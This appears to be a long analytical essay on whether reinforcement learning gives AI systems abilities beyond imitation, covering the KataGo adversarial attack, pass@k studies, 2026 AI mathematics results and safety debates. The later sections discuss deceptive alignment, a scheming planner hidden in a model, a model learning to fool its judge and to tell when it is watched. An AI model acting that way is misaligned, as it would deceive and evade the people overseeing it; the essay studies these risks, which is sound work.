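KataGo is an open-source Go program trained by self-play, and it is far stronger than any professional. In 2022 and 2023, researchers including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played KataGo repeatedly while KataGo's parameters stayed fixed. It eventually won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

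The attacking program beat KataGo with a trick rather than by playing good Go. It let KataGo surround one of its groups with a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo rated its own position as nearly won until it was too late to save the stones. A competent amateur would normally notice the danger in time. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The same attack also worked on other Go programs.

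KataGo's developers added positions like these to its training. In 2024, some of the same researchers tested that defense and two others, and newly trained adversaries still beat all three.

KataGo's strength evidently doesn't come from the understanding an equally strong person would have. A human champion who could see dozens of moves ahead would not miss something obvious to a club player. In self-play, a program learns about the positions it and its copies tend to reach, and KataGo and its copies rarely built such rings of stones.

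A network trained to imitate human games might have the same blind spot, because such rings are rare in those games too. A professional might also show strange weaknesses if an adversary could play them millions of times, with their memory reset after each game, but nobody has run that test. Still, we have centuries of experience with how people fail, whereas nobody suspected this weakness in KataGo until a program searched for it.

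### What games provide that most of life doesn't

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that their method was more powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge." They hoped that similar techniques would help with "other structured problems", such as protein folding. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, described move 37 as a sign that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. How far the method extends depends on how much of what Go provides is also available in other problems.

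According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero started with perfect knowledge of the rules of Go, which its search used to work out the position that would follow a sequence of moves. A company deciding whether to lower its prices has no such exact rules for predicting how its competitors will respond. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned its own model of how a game works, but it still practiced in exact copies of the games.

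Trials in games are also fast. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. A person playing one game a day would need more than 13,000 years to play that many. Running the same number of six-week drug experiments on rats one after another would take over half a million years, and although laboratories can run experiments in parallel, they can't run millions at once.

A game of Go has an unambiguous result, although a computer needs precise scoring rules to determine it. People stop playing once they agree on who owns which parts of the board, and the usual scoring methods can fail if a game ends earlier. The AlphaGo Zero team therefore trained with stricter rules that a computer can apply to any position. Wang and Gleave's group used rules of this kind in an earlier attack on KataGo. Their adversary got KataGo to pass too soon, so KataGo lost under these rules in positions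 that human players would have considered wins for it. Most goals that people care about, such as a good education or a fair contract, are much harder to score.

Go also has only two players, and one wins exactly when the other loses. Strange moves don't in themselves hurt a program, because it never needs its opponent's cooperation. In a negotiation game like Diplomacy, human players have to understand a program before they will ally with it, so play that differs too much from human play can fail.

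### Silver's attempt to go beyond games

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting that the approach behind AlphaGo Zero will work far beyond games. Its stated goal is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge," according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. The article links the company to the plan in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, in which agents use "world models", simulations that predict the results of their actions.

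By the fall of 2026, the company had plenty of money and experienced people. The Decoder reported that it was raising about a billion dollars in its first round. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September Kahn reported that it had named six new "cofounders", including DeepMind veterans, and planned to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. None of the six had founded the company (Constantin, 2026, *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*).

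As far as I know, the company had published no system or experimental results by then, so its claims remain a research plan. A learned world model would have to replace the exact rules that AlphaGo Zero searched with, and it will be wrong in places. A search for the actions with the best predicted results will tend to pick ones whose results the model overestimates, much as the adversary found positions that KataGo evaluated wrongly.

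## Does reinforcement learning give language models abilities that imitation did not?

For some problems, a program can check a model's answer without relying on a learned world model, which can be wrong. It can compare the answer to a math problem with the known answer, run code on test cases, or check a formal proof line by line. Developers now routinely train language models with RL on such problems, and the models have become much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether this training lets a model solve problems it could not solve after imitating human text, or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

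### Training on answers that a program can check

Each round of this training has four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, drawing each one at random from its own probabilities.
2. A program checks the solutions and gives each a reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Training changes the model's parameters so that the successful solutions become more probable.
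4. The changed model writes solutions to the next problems.

In the simplest version, the parameters move in the direction

$$\nabla J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where x is the problem, y is a solution that the model wrote, r(y) is its reward, and ∇ stands for the change in parameters that raises a quantity fastest. A wrong solution has a reward of 0, so it drops out of the average. A right one contributes ∇ log π(y | x), which is what it would contribute if a person had written it and the model were imitating that person. With a pass-or-fail reward, RL therefore comes close to imitating the model's own successes.

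Suppose a model solves a problem one way in 3 percent of its attempts, another way in 1 percent, and fails in the rest. If it learned to imitate its successes perfectly, it would use the first method 75 percent of the time and the second 25 percent. It would then always solve the problem, but only by the two methods it had already used.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an older technique, STaR, that worked this way. A model wrote out its reasoning on many problems, and the researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the reasoning that led to right answers.

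Newer methods also make failed solutions less probable. GRPO, a popular one, weights each solution by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will produce a success in a group of eight less than 1 percent of the time.

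Imitation and RL differ here in who writes the training examples and what selects them. In the first stage of training, the examples are text that people thought worth writing down. In the RL stage, the model writes its own examples and a checker selects among them. Some methods mix the two. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzes a design in which a model writes out its reasoning and gets a higher reward the more probability it then assigns to a known reference answer. One part of the resulting update trains the model to imitate the reference answer, and the other reinforces the reasoning that led up to it.

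In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it made by applying RL directly to a base model, without first training it on human-written solutions. Simple rules checked the final answer and the format. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school contest, the share of attempts with the right answer rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, according to the company's first report. The solutions also grew longer, and the model more often went back to re-evaluate earlier steps. The RL stage included no examples of this behavior, though the base model had been trained on a great deal of text by people who do it.

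### Counting successes over many attempts

The AIME scores are averages for a single attempt. The base model might have found many of the same solutions if it had been allowed to try more often. To find out, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and its score on a test is the average over all the problems.

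Suppose a base model can solve 80 of 100 problems, each in 5 percent of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solves 60 of the problems, each in 80 percent of its attempts, and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 percent | 48 percent |
| 16 | 45 percent | 60 percent |
| 256 | 80 percent | 60 percent |

The RL version succeeds twelve times as often on the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it at the 28th. An experiment that stopped at 16 attempts would not show this.

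Researchers don't know p, so they draw n solutions, count the correct ones, c, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k solutions picked from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 10 solutions are right, for example, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78 percent.

Even when k is large, a measured pass@k of zero doesn't show whether a model never solves a problem or solves it extremely rarely. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, its pass@256 is about 0.03 percent, so an experiment would almost certainly record a zero.

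Pass@256 matters more in practice when something can pick out the right answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate 256 programs and keep one that passes, but someone who asks for legal advice gets one answer and needs it to be right.

### Where base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to their RL-trained versions. They tested the models on six sets of math problems, on programming, and on math questions with images. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the RL versions did better. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and usually pulled ahead. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

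The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model itself, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| | Solved on the first attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 percent | 69.1 percent |
| After 150 steps of RL | 25.1 percent | 68.3 percent |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 percent | 66.6 percent |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 percent | 63.9 percent |

Longer training made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it could solve. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and an RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one batch of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

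Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RL methods can achieve. They also say that RL often shrinks the range of problems a model can solve, but their tables support this less firmly. When they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with five other RL algorithms, it solved between 67.0 and 69.7 percent of the 821 problems when given 256 attempts at each, about as many as the base model. On an easier set, the models trained with each of the six algorithms solved slightly more problems than the base model did with the same number of attempts.

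To see whether the RL models reasoned in new ways, the team measured the probability the base model assigned to the RL models' solutions. It was quite high, which suggests the base model could have written them itself. However, the test used only two AIME problems.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) reports the same pattern in newer models. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 10.3 to 19.8 percent at k = 1. At k = 256, the base model and the RL version both scored about 61 percent.

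They then looked for the source of the gain. In one experiment, the base model wrote each next token unless the RL model, given the same solution so far, had a different most probable token, in which case they used the RL model's token. The RL model supplied only about 4 percent of the tokens, but this recovered 90.5 percent of its advantage at k = 1.

The RL model nearly always began with the word "Alright". When the researchers made the base model begin the same way and write everything else itself, it recovered 35 percent of the gain from RL. The word probably steers the model toward a kind of worked solution that was already in its training data. If so, RL worked partly by selecting which writing the model imitates. This resembles Sutskever's idea of asking the model to write as a better author would, except that training found a prompt that worked.

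Making the base model copy the RL model's other habits by rule did not help. The RL model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" in certain kinds of places, its score fell from 10.0 to 4.5 percent. The RL model had apparently learned when it was useful to pause.

The combination of the two models also solved 67.5 percent of the problems in 256 attempts, more than the RL model's 61.4 percent. The RL model's choices were therefore useful on more problems than it could solve alone. The combination's lead over the base model was too small to rule out chance.

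### Where they don't catch up

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier experiments stopped training too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming, science questions and logic puzzles. On some tasks the starting model failed however many times they sampled it, while the trained model succeeded. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. In mathematics, where it was already fairly good, training sometimes brought little or no improvement when they sampled many answers per problem.

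*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a clear case from programming, in which models translate descriptions of what a program should do into precise conditions that a computer can test. After 256 attempts, the RL version had solved 96.3 percent of the problems and its starting model 85.7 percent. The RL version solved 33 problems that the starting model never did, while the starting model solved only one that the RL version never did. With 8 attempts, the RL version already outperformed the starting model with 256.

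*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a wide lead over their base versions as k increased, but the lead of a model with 1.5 billion parameters shrank. The experiment went only to k = 16, so the base versions might still overtake the trained models at higher k, as base models did in the experiments by Yue and colleagues.

Artificial tasks give researchers more control over what a model already knows. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented functions that transform strings of letters and taught a model each function separately. They then used RL to train it on problems that combined two functions. The model learned to solve these and could also handle longer combinations that it had never practiced. Training by next-token prediction on the same data did not produce this ability. At each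 step, RL may be close to training a model to imitate its own successes, but those successes change as the model does, which a fixed set of examples can't reproduce.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue trained small models from scratch on synthetic problems so they could vary the first stage of training and the RL stage separately. RL raised pass@128 only when the first stage had left room for improvement and the RL problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do.

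*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that problems that are too hard don't help because none of the model's attempts is right, so there is nothing to reinforce. It proposes having a stronger teacher give small hints on such problems until some attempts succeed and RL can reinforce them. The new ability would then come partly from the teacher.

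### Why the results differ

A model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If RL on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 90 percent, the model will solve the 20-step problem 12 percent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this the "multiplicative barrier" and argues that RL can give a model a new capability without giving it any new knowledge. The base model could already do each step, but it would not have produced the full solution in any realistic number of attempts.

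On this account, both camps may be right about their own experiments. The base models that Yue and Zhang tested could already solve most of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, so RL had few left to make solvable. ProRL's small model had much more to learn about its puzzles.

*AuXSpec* started with a model already fine-tuned for the task, rather than a base model. Fine-tuning can itself reduce the variety of a model's answers, so the original base model might have done better at large k. The gap between the *AuXSpec* models was also still closing, from 13.0 points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256.

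The length and variety of training probably matter too, but it's hard to say how. ProRL trained longer and on more kinds of problems. It also penalized the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, and replaced that copy from time to time. In contrast, Yue's model became narrower with longer training, and its pass@128 got much worse when Yue and colleagues added a similar penalty without replacing the reference copy. No experiment here varies these factors one at a time on the same model and problems.

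Some of the base models' successes may also have been lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. Guessing favors a model that gives more varied answers. In 16 attempts, Zhang's base model gave an average of 9.4 different answers per problem, and the RL version gave 8.0. The researchers graded only the final answer, so a lucky guess counted as correct.

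Yue's team checked whether the correct answers were lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on five of six problems, excluding a seventh that was unclear, and the RL version had done so on four of six. So some of the successes were probably luck, but most weren't. The base model also overtook the RL version in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

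The sampling method may also hide some of a base model's ability. Yue, Zhang and *AuXSpec* all used a common setting that discards the least probable next tokens, which together make up about 5 percent of the probability. A solution that depends on one of those tokens will never appear, no matter how many attempts the model makes.

Imitation can also widen the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues tested a model that had learned from worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained with RL. The smaller model solved considerably more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tried. It was imitating a better demonstrator, as the chess networks that learned from Stockfish did. The experiment doesn't show whether DeepSeek-R1's solutions were better because of RL or because of its size and its own early training.

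### Checking can be easier than producing

Checking a number's factors is much easier than finding them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this kind of difference explains why RL helps language models at all.

Swamy and colleagues began with a puzzle about training on human preferences. Suppose people compare pairs of summaries and mark the better one. Developers can train a model directly to make the preferred summaries more probable. Or they can first train a reward model to predict which summary people would prefer, then use RL to train the summarizer to score well with it. Both routes use the same human judgments, and by information theory, a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the judgments it learned from. They prove that the two routes lead to the same result under ideal conditions, if the reward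 model and the summarizer can represent equivalent sets of functions.

In practice, the second route, which uses a reward model, worked better. Researchers trained summarizers both ways with the same data, starting model and optimizer. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the summaries from the reward-model route. The advantage was about 10 to 12 percentage points, whether the researchers used all the preference data or only part of it.

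Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for RL's advantage over direct training. Extra training prompts barely helped, and the advantage remained when all the training summaries came from one model. They found the most support for the idea that a good reward model, which judges summaries, is simpler than a good summarizer and so takes fewer examples to learn. RL then has to search only among summarizers that would score well under a fairly simple reward model, rather than among all possible summarizers as direct training does. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the summarizer identified good summaries about as well as one the same size as the summarizer.

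If that explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is no easier than producing. To test this, the team first asked for summaries of only two words, which are about as easy to write as to judge. RL improved the results by about 1 point at most. They then scored summaries by how much of their wording matched a particular human summary. A judge that had learned this score would need the human summary, which it could then simply copy. RL did not improve the results in this test.

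The experiments used fairly small models and one kind of task, and the team presents its explanation as the one that held up best in its tests. The case for RL should be stronger in mathematics, because a proof checker provides new information about every attempt, while a reward model for summaries only reuses the human judgments it was trained on.

### Models that write their own problems

People also write most of the problems that models train on, so the supply of good ones could run out. Go programs avoid this through self-play, because a stronger opponent automatically creates harder positions. Several projects have tried something similar with language models.

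In Absolute Zero (2025), one model both invented small programming puzzles and solved them, while a Python interpreter checked the answers. The model received a larger reward for inventing harder puzzles, but none for puzzles it always or never solved. It improved at programming and mathematics without any human-written problems in this stage, though its base model had already learned from human text.

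The interpreter is essential because a model that trains on its own majority answers will eventually reinforce mistakes that most of its attempts share. R-Zero, another system from 2025, had a model invent math problems without known answers and treated the solver's most common answer as the right one. As the problems became harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from about 79 to 63 percent.

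Self-play without any outside check may add nothing to imitation. In a method called SPIN, a model learns to prefer human demonstrations to its own outputs. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in one version of SPIN, the average update is the same as in ordinary imitation of the demonstrations.

Even with a perfect way to check answers, a model needs to practice on problems that teach it something useful. In Go, the only aim is to win, so any opponent that is hard to beat is worth practicing against. But a model can invent endless puzzles that are difficult and pointless, and checking the answers with an interpreter doesn't show which puzzles are useful.

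### The mathematical results of 2026

In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of the problems, hadn't known about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Less than a year later, language models were producing solutions that nobody had found.

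At the start of August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its next model, Astra. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*, every problem had been open for at least a decade. The company also published complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Bloom called the results "big news". Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have also announced advances in mathematics.

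Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to check that the statement means the same as the original problem and decide whether the result is interesting. In early August, SiliconANGLE noted that none of the ten results had gone through peer review.

On September 8, OpenAI announced a much more famous result, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time, and there is a million-dollar prize for the answer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the proof describes a fluid that starts smooth and at rest and then breaks down, which settles the problem in one of its official forms. OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof and said it didn't intend to claim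 the prize.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have had great difficulty learning anything from its 166 pages. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the proof's approach. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. The model solved a problem that no person was known to have solved, but people had already made substantial progress on it.

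In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says that many of the proofs had Lean versions and that OpenAI planned to add more. People had to check the remaining proofs by reading them, which is a large task with so many specialized manuscripts.

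A company can choose which successes to publish, so a fixed set of problems gives a better idea of how often models succeed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose for their difficulty and interest, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. The organizers wrote or approved the formal statements in advance, so a model can't succeed by proving something easier. Models that finished training before August can't have memorized the answers, because none existed.

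Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra, the released version of the model behind the August results, solved 2, or 3 percent. By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17, and OpenAI's October release accounted for many of these. Epoch AI lists outside solutions separately because they didn't follow the benchmark's rules.

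A system that settles questions experts had left open for decades has abilities that its demonstrators did not show. Such discovery is the ceiling that Silver and Sutton cared about most. It is much less clear that RL produced these abilities.

### How much of this came from RL

TechSpot connects the Navier–Stokes result with a wider effort to train models on tasks that have clear pass-or-fail signals. This is plausible, since proofs in Lean are ideal for such training. Business Standard reports that OpenAI said an internal model resolved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training." This suggests that recent training mattered, but it doesn't show what kind of training was used.

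Search at answer time clearly played a part. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes. They took about 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, according to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. That averages 13 million tokens per agent, and the total is half the size of the archive of pre-1931 text that talkie learned from. Most of OpenAI's results took far less. The company puts the average for the October release at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service.

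The first stage of training may have contributed just as much. OpenAI says the Navier–Stokes model is "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, but hasn't said how much of the improvement came from predicting more text with a larger network and how much from RL. A better base model would help with both search and RL, because each depends on the model producing something good often enough for a checker to find it.

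When the August results came out, eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out that OpenAI had failed on other major problems without disclosing how many, or how much human guidance the model had received. The October release did include statistics on the problems attempted, which helps in judging how often the model succeeds, but it doesn't separate the contributions of RL, search and the base model. Epoch AI had noted when it announced its benchmark that companies disclosed little about the experiments behind their best results.

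To test whether RL gave its model new abilities, OpenAI would have to give the base model the same number of agents and tokens and the same proof checker, and see how many of the problems it solved. As far as is publicly known, no company has reported such a test on a frontier model. RL may have taught the model ways of doing mathematics that nobody had written down. It may also have made a very good imitator reliable enough for 10,000 copies to complete an argument that people had begun.

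## Would values learned by imitation govern abilities gained by optimization?

Developers who use RL to make a language model better at mathematics reward it for output that works, whether or not a person would have written it. The model got most of its apparent decency earlier, by imitating people. What happens to that decency depends partly on how much protection imitation originally gave.

### Why a good imitator might be safe

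Cohen and Hutter give the most direct defense of imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They consider whether an advanced system that only imitates people could take total control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. No person has ever had total control of humanity, and very few people who got it would accept everyone's death. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of anybody. An advanced imitator is by definition good at imitating, so it probably wouldn't do this.

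According to the argument, an imitator becomes safer as it improves, because it resembles people more closely. This is unusual, since a more capable RL agent pursues its reward more effectively, including by means nobody wanted.

But the fact that nobody has taken over the whole world depends on how little one person can do as well as on what people want. Some rulers surely would have done it if they could. The fact that few people would accept extinction depends only on their values. If a system gains abilities that no person has had, only this unwillingness to accept extinction still protects anyone.

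Cross-entropy also penalizes strange behavior only in proportion to how often it occurs. If an imitator has a one in a million chance, at each step, of doing something no person would do, this adds about a millionth of a nat (a unit of cross-entropy) to its average error, which is probably too little for training to remove. Over a billion steps, the imitator would do about a thousand such things. Scattered lapses wouldn't amount to a takeover, though, because that needs a long series of steps toward one end. So the more serious objections are about whether something inside the imitator could coordinate such lapses.

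### A planner inside the predictor

In 2008, Yudkowsky suggested that the part of an AI that directs its attention might try to seize the world's resources to predict people better. Predicting people well requires choosing what to think about, and those choices serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to reach with control of the world's resources.

Cohen and Hutter respond by working out what this inner planner would believe about the effects of its own choices. Suppose it decides which lines to examine when the system predicts a move in a recorded chess game. Its choices have only ever affected the calculation, so the simple theory that they affect nothing else explains everything it has observed. A richer theory adds that the calculation runs on a computer on Earth, where some choices might affect other things. This theory is more complicated and explains nothing more,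 so the planner has no reason to adopt it.

To plan, a system that predicts people would have to know what would happen if it chose differently. A critic might answer that such a system already knows about Earth and its computers, but Cohen and Hutter argue that connecting its possible choices to the outside world requires an additional piece of theory, however much it knows about that world.

Yudkowsky made the argument more briefly in 2023, saying that a system that can simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan, and might use it. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine takes in a goal and a set of possible actions, then returns a plan. Returning a plan doesn't carry it out. For example, the routine could work out which emails would get a factory to build computers without sending any of them.

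These replies are fairly convincing for a system that only predicts. They are weaker when developers connect the system to an email account, because its emails are then sent, although they would still be the emails a person would send. Outcome feedback weakens the replies much more, because an RL agent's reward can depend on what happened after it acted, so modeling how its choices affect the outside world improves its score. RL can therefore encourage the kind of planner that Cohen and Hutter consider implausible in an imitator.

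### An imitator that only pretends

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a possibility they called deceptive alignment, in which a system with its own goals recognizes that it is in training and behaves as its trainers want so that training won't change those goals. After release, it pursues them. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples were RL agents, but they consider a version for imitators. A deceptive imitator could match the human data as well as an honest one, so cross-entropy alone wouldn't distinguish them.

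Their first reply is that such a system needs beliefs that imitation gives it no reason to form. It would have to believe that it persists from one training update to the next, and that its outputs determine how training changes it. It would also need some idea of which part of the world it is, which it could not work out from physics alone. This reply seems weaker for language models than for other imitators, since their training text includes a great deal about how developers train language models. A model might pick up the beliefs from that text, even if prediction didn't otherwise require them.

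In the second reply, Cohen and Hutter say they expect training to replace the scheming part of a deceptive imitator with something simpler, or to put its parameters to better use. Any such imitator has to contain something that works out what a person would do. They remark that a rock could do the schemer's only useful job during training, which is to pass that answer along.

That may not happen reliably. Training changes a parameter only when a small change to it would affect the prediction. If the schemer always passes the right answer along, small changes to it may not affect the prediction, so training could leave it in place.

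The schemer might also share its parameters with the part that predicts people. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network that learns to identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists on recordings, then gradually loses the second ability if training continues on pictures alone. But people scheme too, so predicting them keeps using whatever the model uses to represent scheming.

Cohen and Hutter concede that their second reply isn't conclusive and depends on the design of the network. They report no experiments. Still, they make a good case that imitation alone is unlikely to produce deception.

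They also limit their conclusion to imitation. They see little risk from imitators but more from RL agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be competent rather than to resemble people. Developers now routinely train language models in both ways, so the argument covers only the first stage, imitation.

### Adding the ability to learn

Wyeth's safety proposal, which led to his debate with Byrnes about AlphaZero, depended on imitators being safe in roughly this way. Byrnes replied that a pure imitator would be too weak for the proposal to work, because it can't keep learning over months and years as people do. If developers gave it a way to keep learning, it would no longer be a pure imitator, and the argument for its safety would no longer apply.

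His example is a system that learns the video game Pac-Man by imitating players who are all very nice to the ghosts. Its developers then train it further with RL, using the game's score as the reward. He expects it to quickly stop being nice to the ghosts.

Wyeth tried to avoid the dilemma by having the system imitate how people learn as well. It would still train only to match people, but over longer periods, so that it also matched how they change as they learn. If this worked, the system would acquire new knowledge as a person does, presumably with a person's scruples. But the approach relies on an algorithm that nobody has built yet.

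The dilemma shows that one argument for safety stops working, but not that the system becomes dangerous. In Pac-Man, eating ghosts earns points, so maximizing the score directly conflicts with the habit of kindness. Other habits might not lower the score, or might even raise it.

One idealized form of RL makes the difference clear. In each update, it multiplies the probability of every action by e raised to a step size η times the action's average reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For a system that can either lie or tell the truth, n updates give

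$$\frac{\pi_n(\text{lie})}{\pi_n(\text{truth})}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{lie})}{\pi_0(\text{truth})}\;e^{\,\eta n\Delta}$$

where π₀ is the policy learned by imitation and Δ is how much more reward lying earns on average. Suppose the imitator lies 1 percent of the time and η is 1.

| Effect of lying on average reward | Chance of lying after 100 updates |
|---|---|
| Raises it by 0.1 | 99.6 percent |
| None | 1 percent |
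| Lowers it by 0.1 | About 1 in 2 million |

Real networks are more complicated, because changing their behavior in one situation also changes it in others. But the calculation shows that optimizing for results can destroy an imitated habit, leave it unchanged or strengthen it, depending on how the habit affects the reward.

### Does learning from results make a system ruthless?

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that strong optimization will usually work against decency. Even a mild aim like making a person happy becomes an aim to maximize the chance that they are happy, which could be done by drugging them by force. Similarly, a penalty for lying becomes a penalty for getting caught lying. He agrees that today's language models aren't like this, but thinks that is because nearly all their abilities still come from imitation.

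In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes explains why he doesn't expect the good influence of imitation to last. He imagines millions of language models that spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world, inventing new sciences as people have done since the Stone Age. If the models keep whatever new ideas seem right, he argues, their errors will pile up until they produce nonsense, so they have to select ideas by results. Over the centuries, the selected ideas make up more and more of what the models learn from, until human text hardly influences them.

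If the amount of training data doubled every century, human text would make up less than 0.1 percent of it after a thousand years. Human text could still have a large influence, because values that a system learns early could affect which projects it takes on and what it counts as success, and so affect nearly everything it learns later.

Several replies develop this idea from the human case. Byrnes himself thinks that people use a form of RL constantly, for example when a mathematician stops trying a kind of proof that keeps failing, yet most people aren't ruthless. One commenter suggests that people interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have, set smaller goals that fit those values, and often notice when success at a smaller goal has stopped serving the larger one. For example, someone who starts a company to sell cheap medicine learns from its sales figures, but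 may also notice when a way to raise sales no longer helps patients. The commenter proposes repeating an AI's character training throughout its later learning, so that its share of the total training never shrinks toward zero.

Byrnes thinks human restraint comes from a separate source, evolved social instincts that make kindness rewarding in itself and remain active throughout life. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* explores using these instincts as a model for AI, but describes writing code that would produce such motives as an unsolved problem.

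He also doubts that repeated character training would keep working. The training relies on a pattern in human text, where people who say they will be honest usually go on to be honest. A model that has drifted far from human text might no longer connect the statement with the behavior. Developers could instead have a fixed copy of an earlier model judge the newer one, but he expects a strong optimizer to learn to fool the copy.

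The human case refutes the claim that learning from results always makes a mind ruthless. But it doesn't show that values acquired by imitation are enough to prevent ruthlessness, since people may stay decent only because their instincts keep rewarding decency.

Another commenter argues that pretending to care is a losing strategy when others watch closely. Developers can observe everything an AI does and rerun situations with small changes. People evolved under much weaker scrutiny, and most came to care sincerely about their friends. Byrnes replies that a clever pretender can copy any behavior that works for a sincere agent, and can often tell when somebody is watching. He concludes that RL would at best favor neither, and would more likely favor the pretender.

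If a habit has no effect on reward, though, the starting point matters a great deal, because in the calculation above such a habit stays as common as imitation left it. Byrnes's conclusion therefore depends on deception increasing reward often enough during training, which will vary with the tasks and with how well developers check the results.

He names three results that would seem to conflict with his theory. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a model by RL alone, starting from random parameters, and it turned out not to be ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model behaved well after so much RL that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. And he might be confused if RL produced solutions that the base model had essentially no chance of producing, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. He adds that being confused wouldn't necessarily change his mind.

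### How the values could fail to carry over

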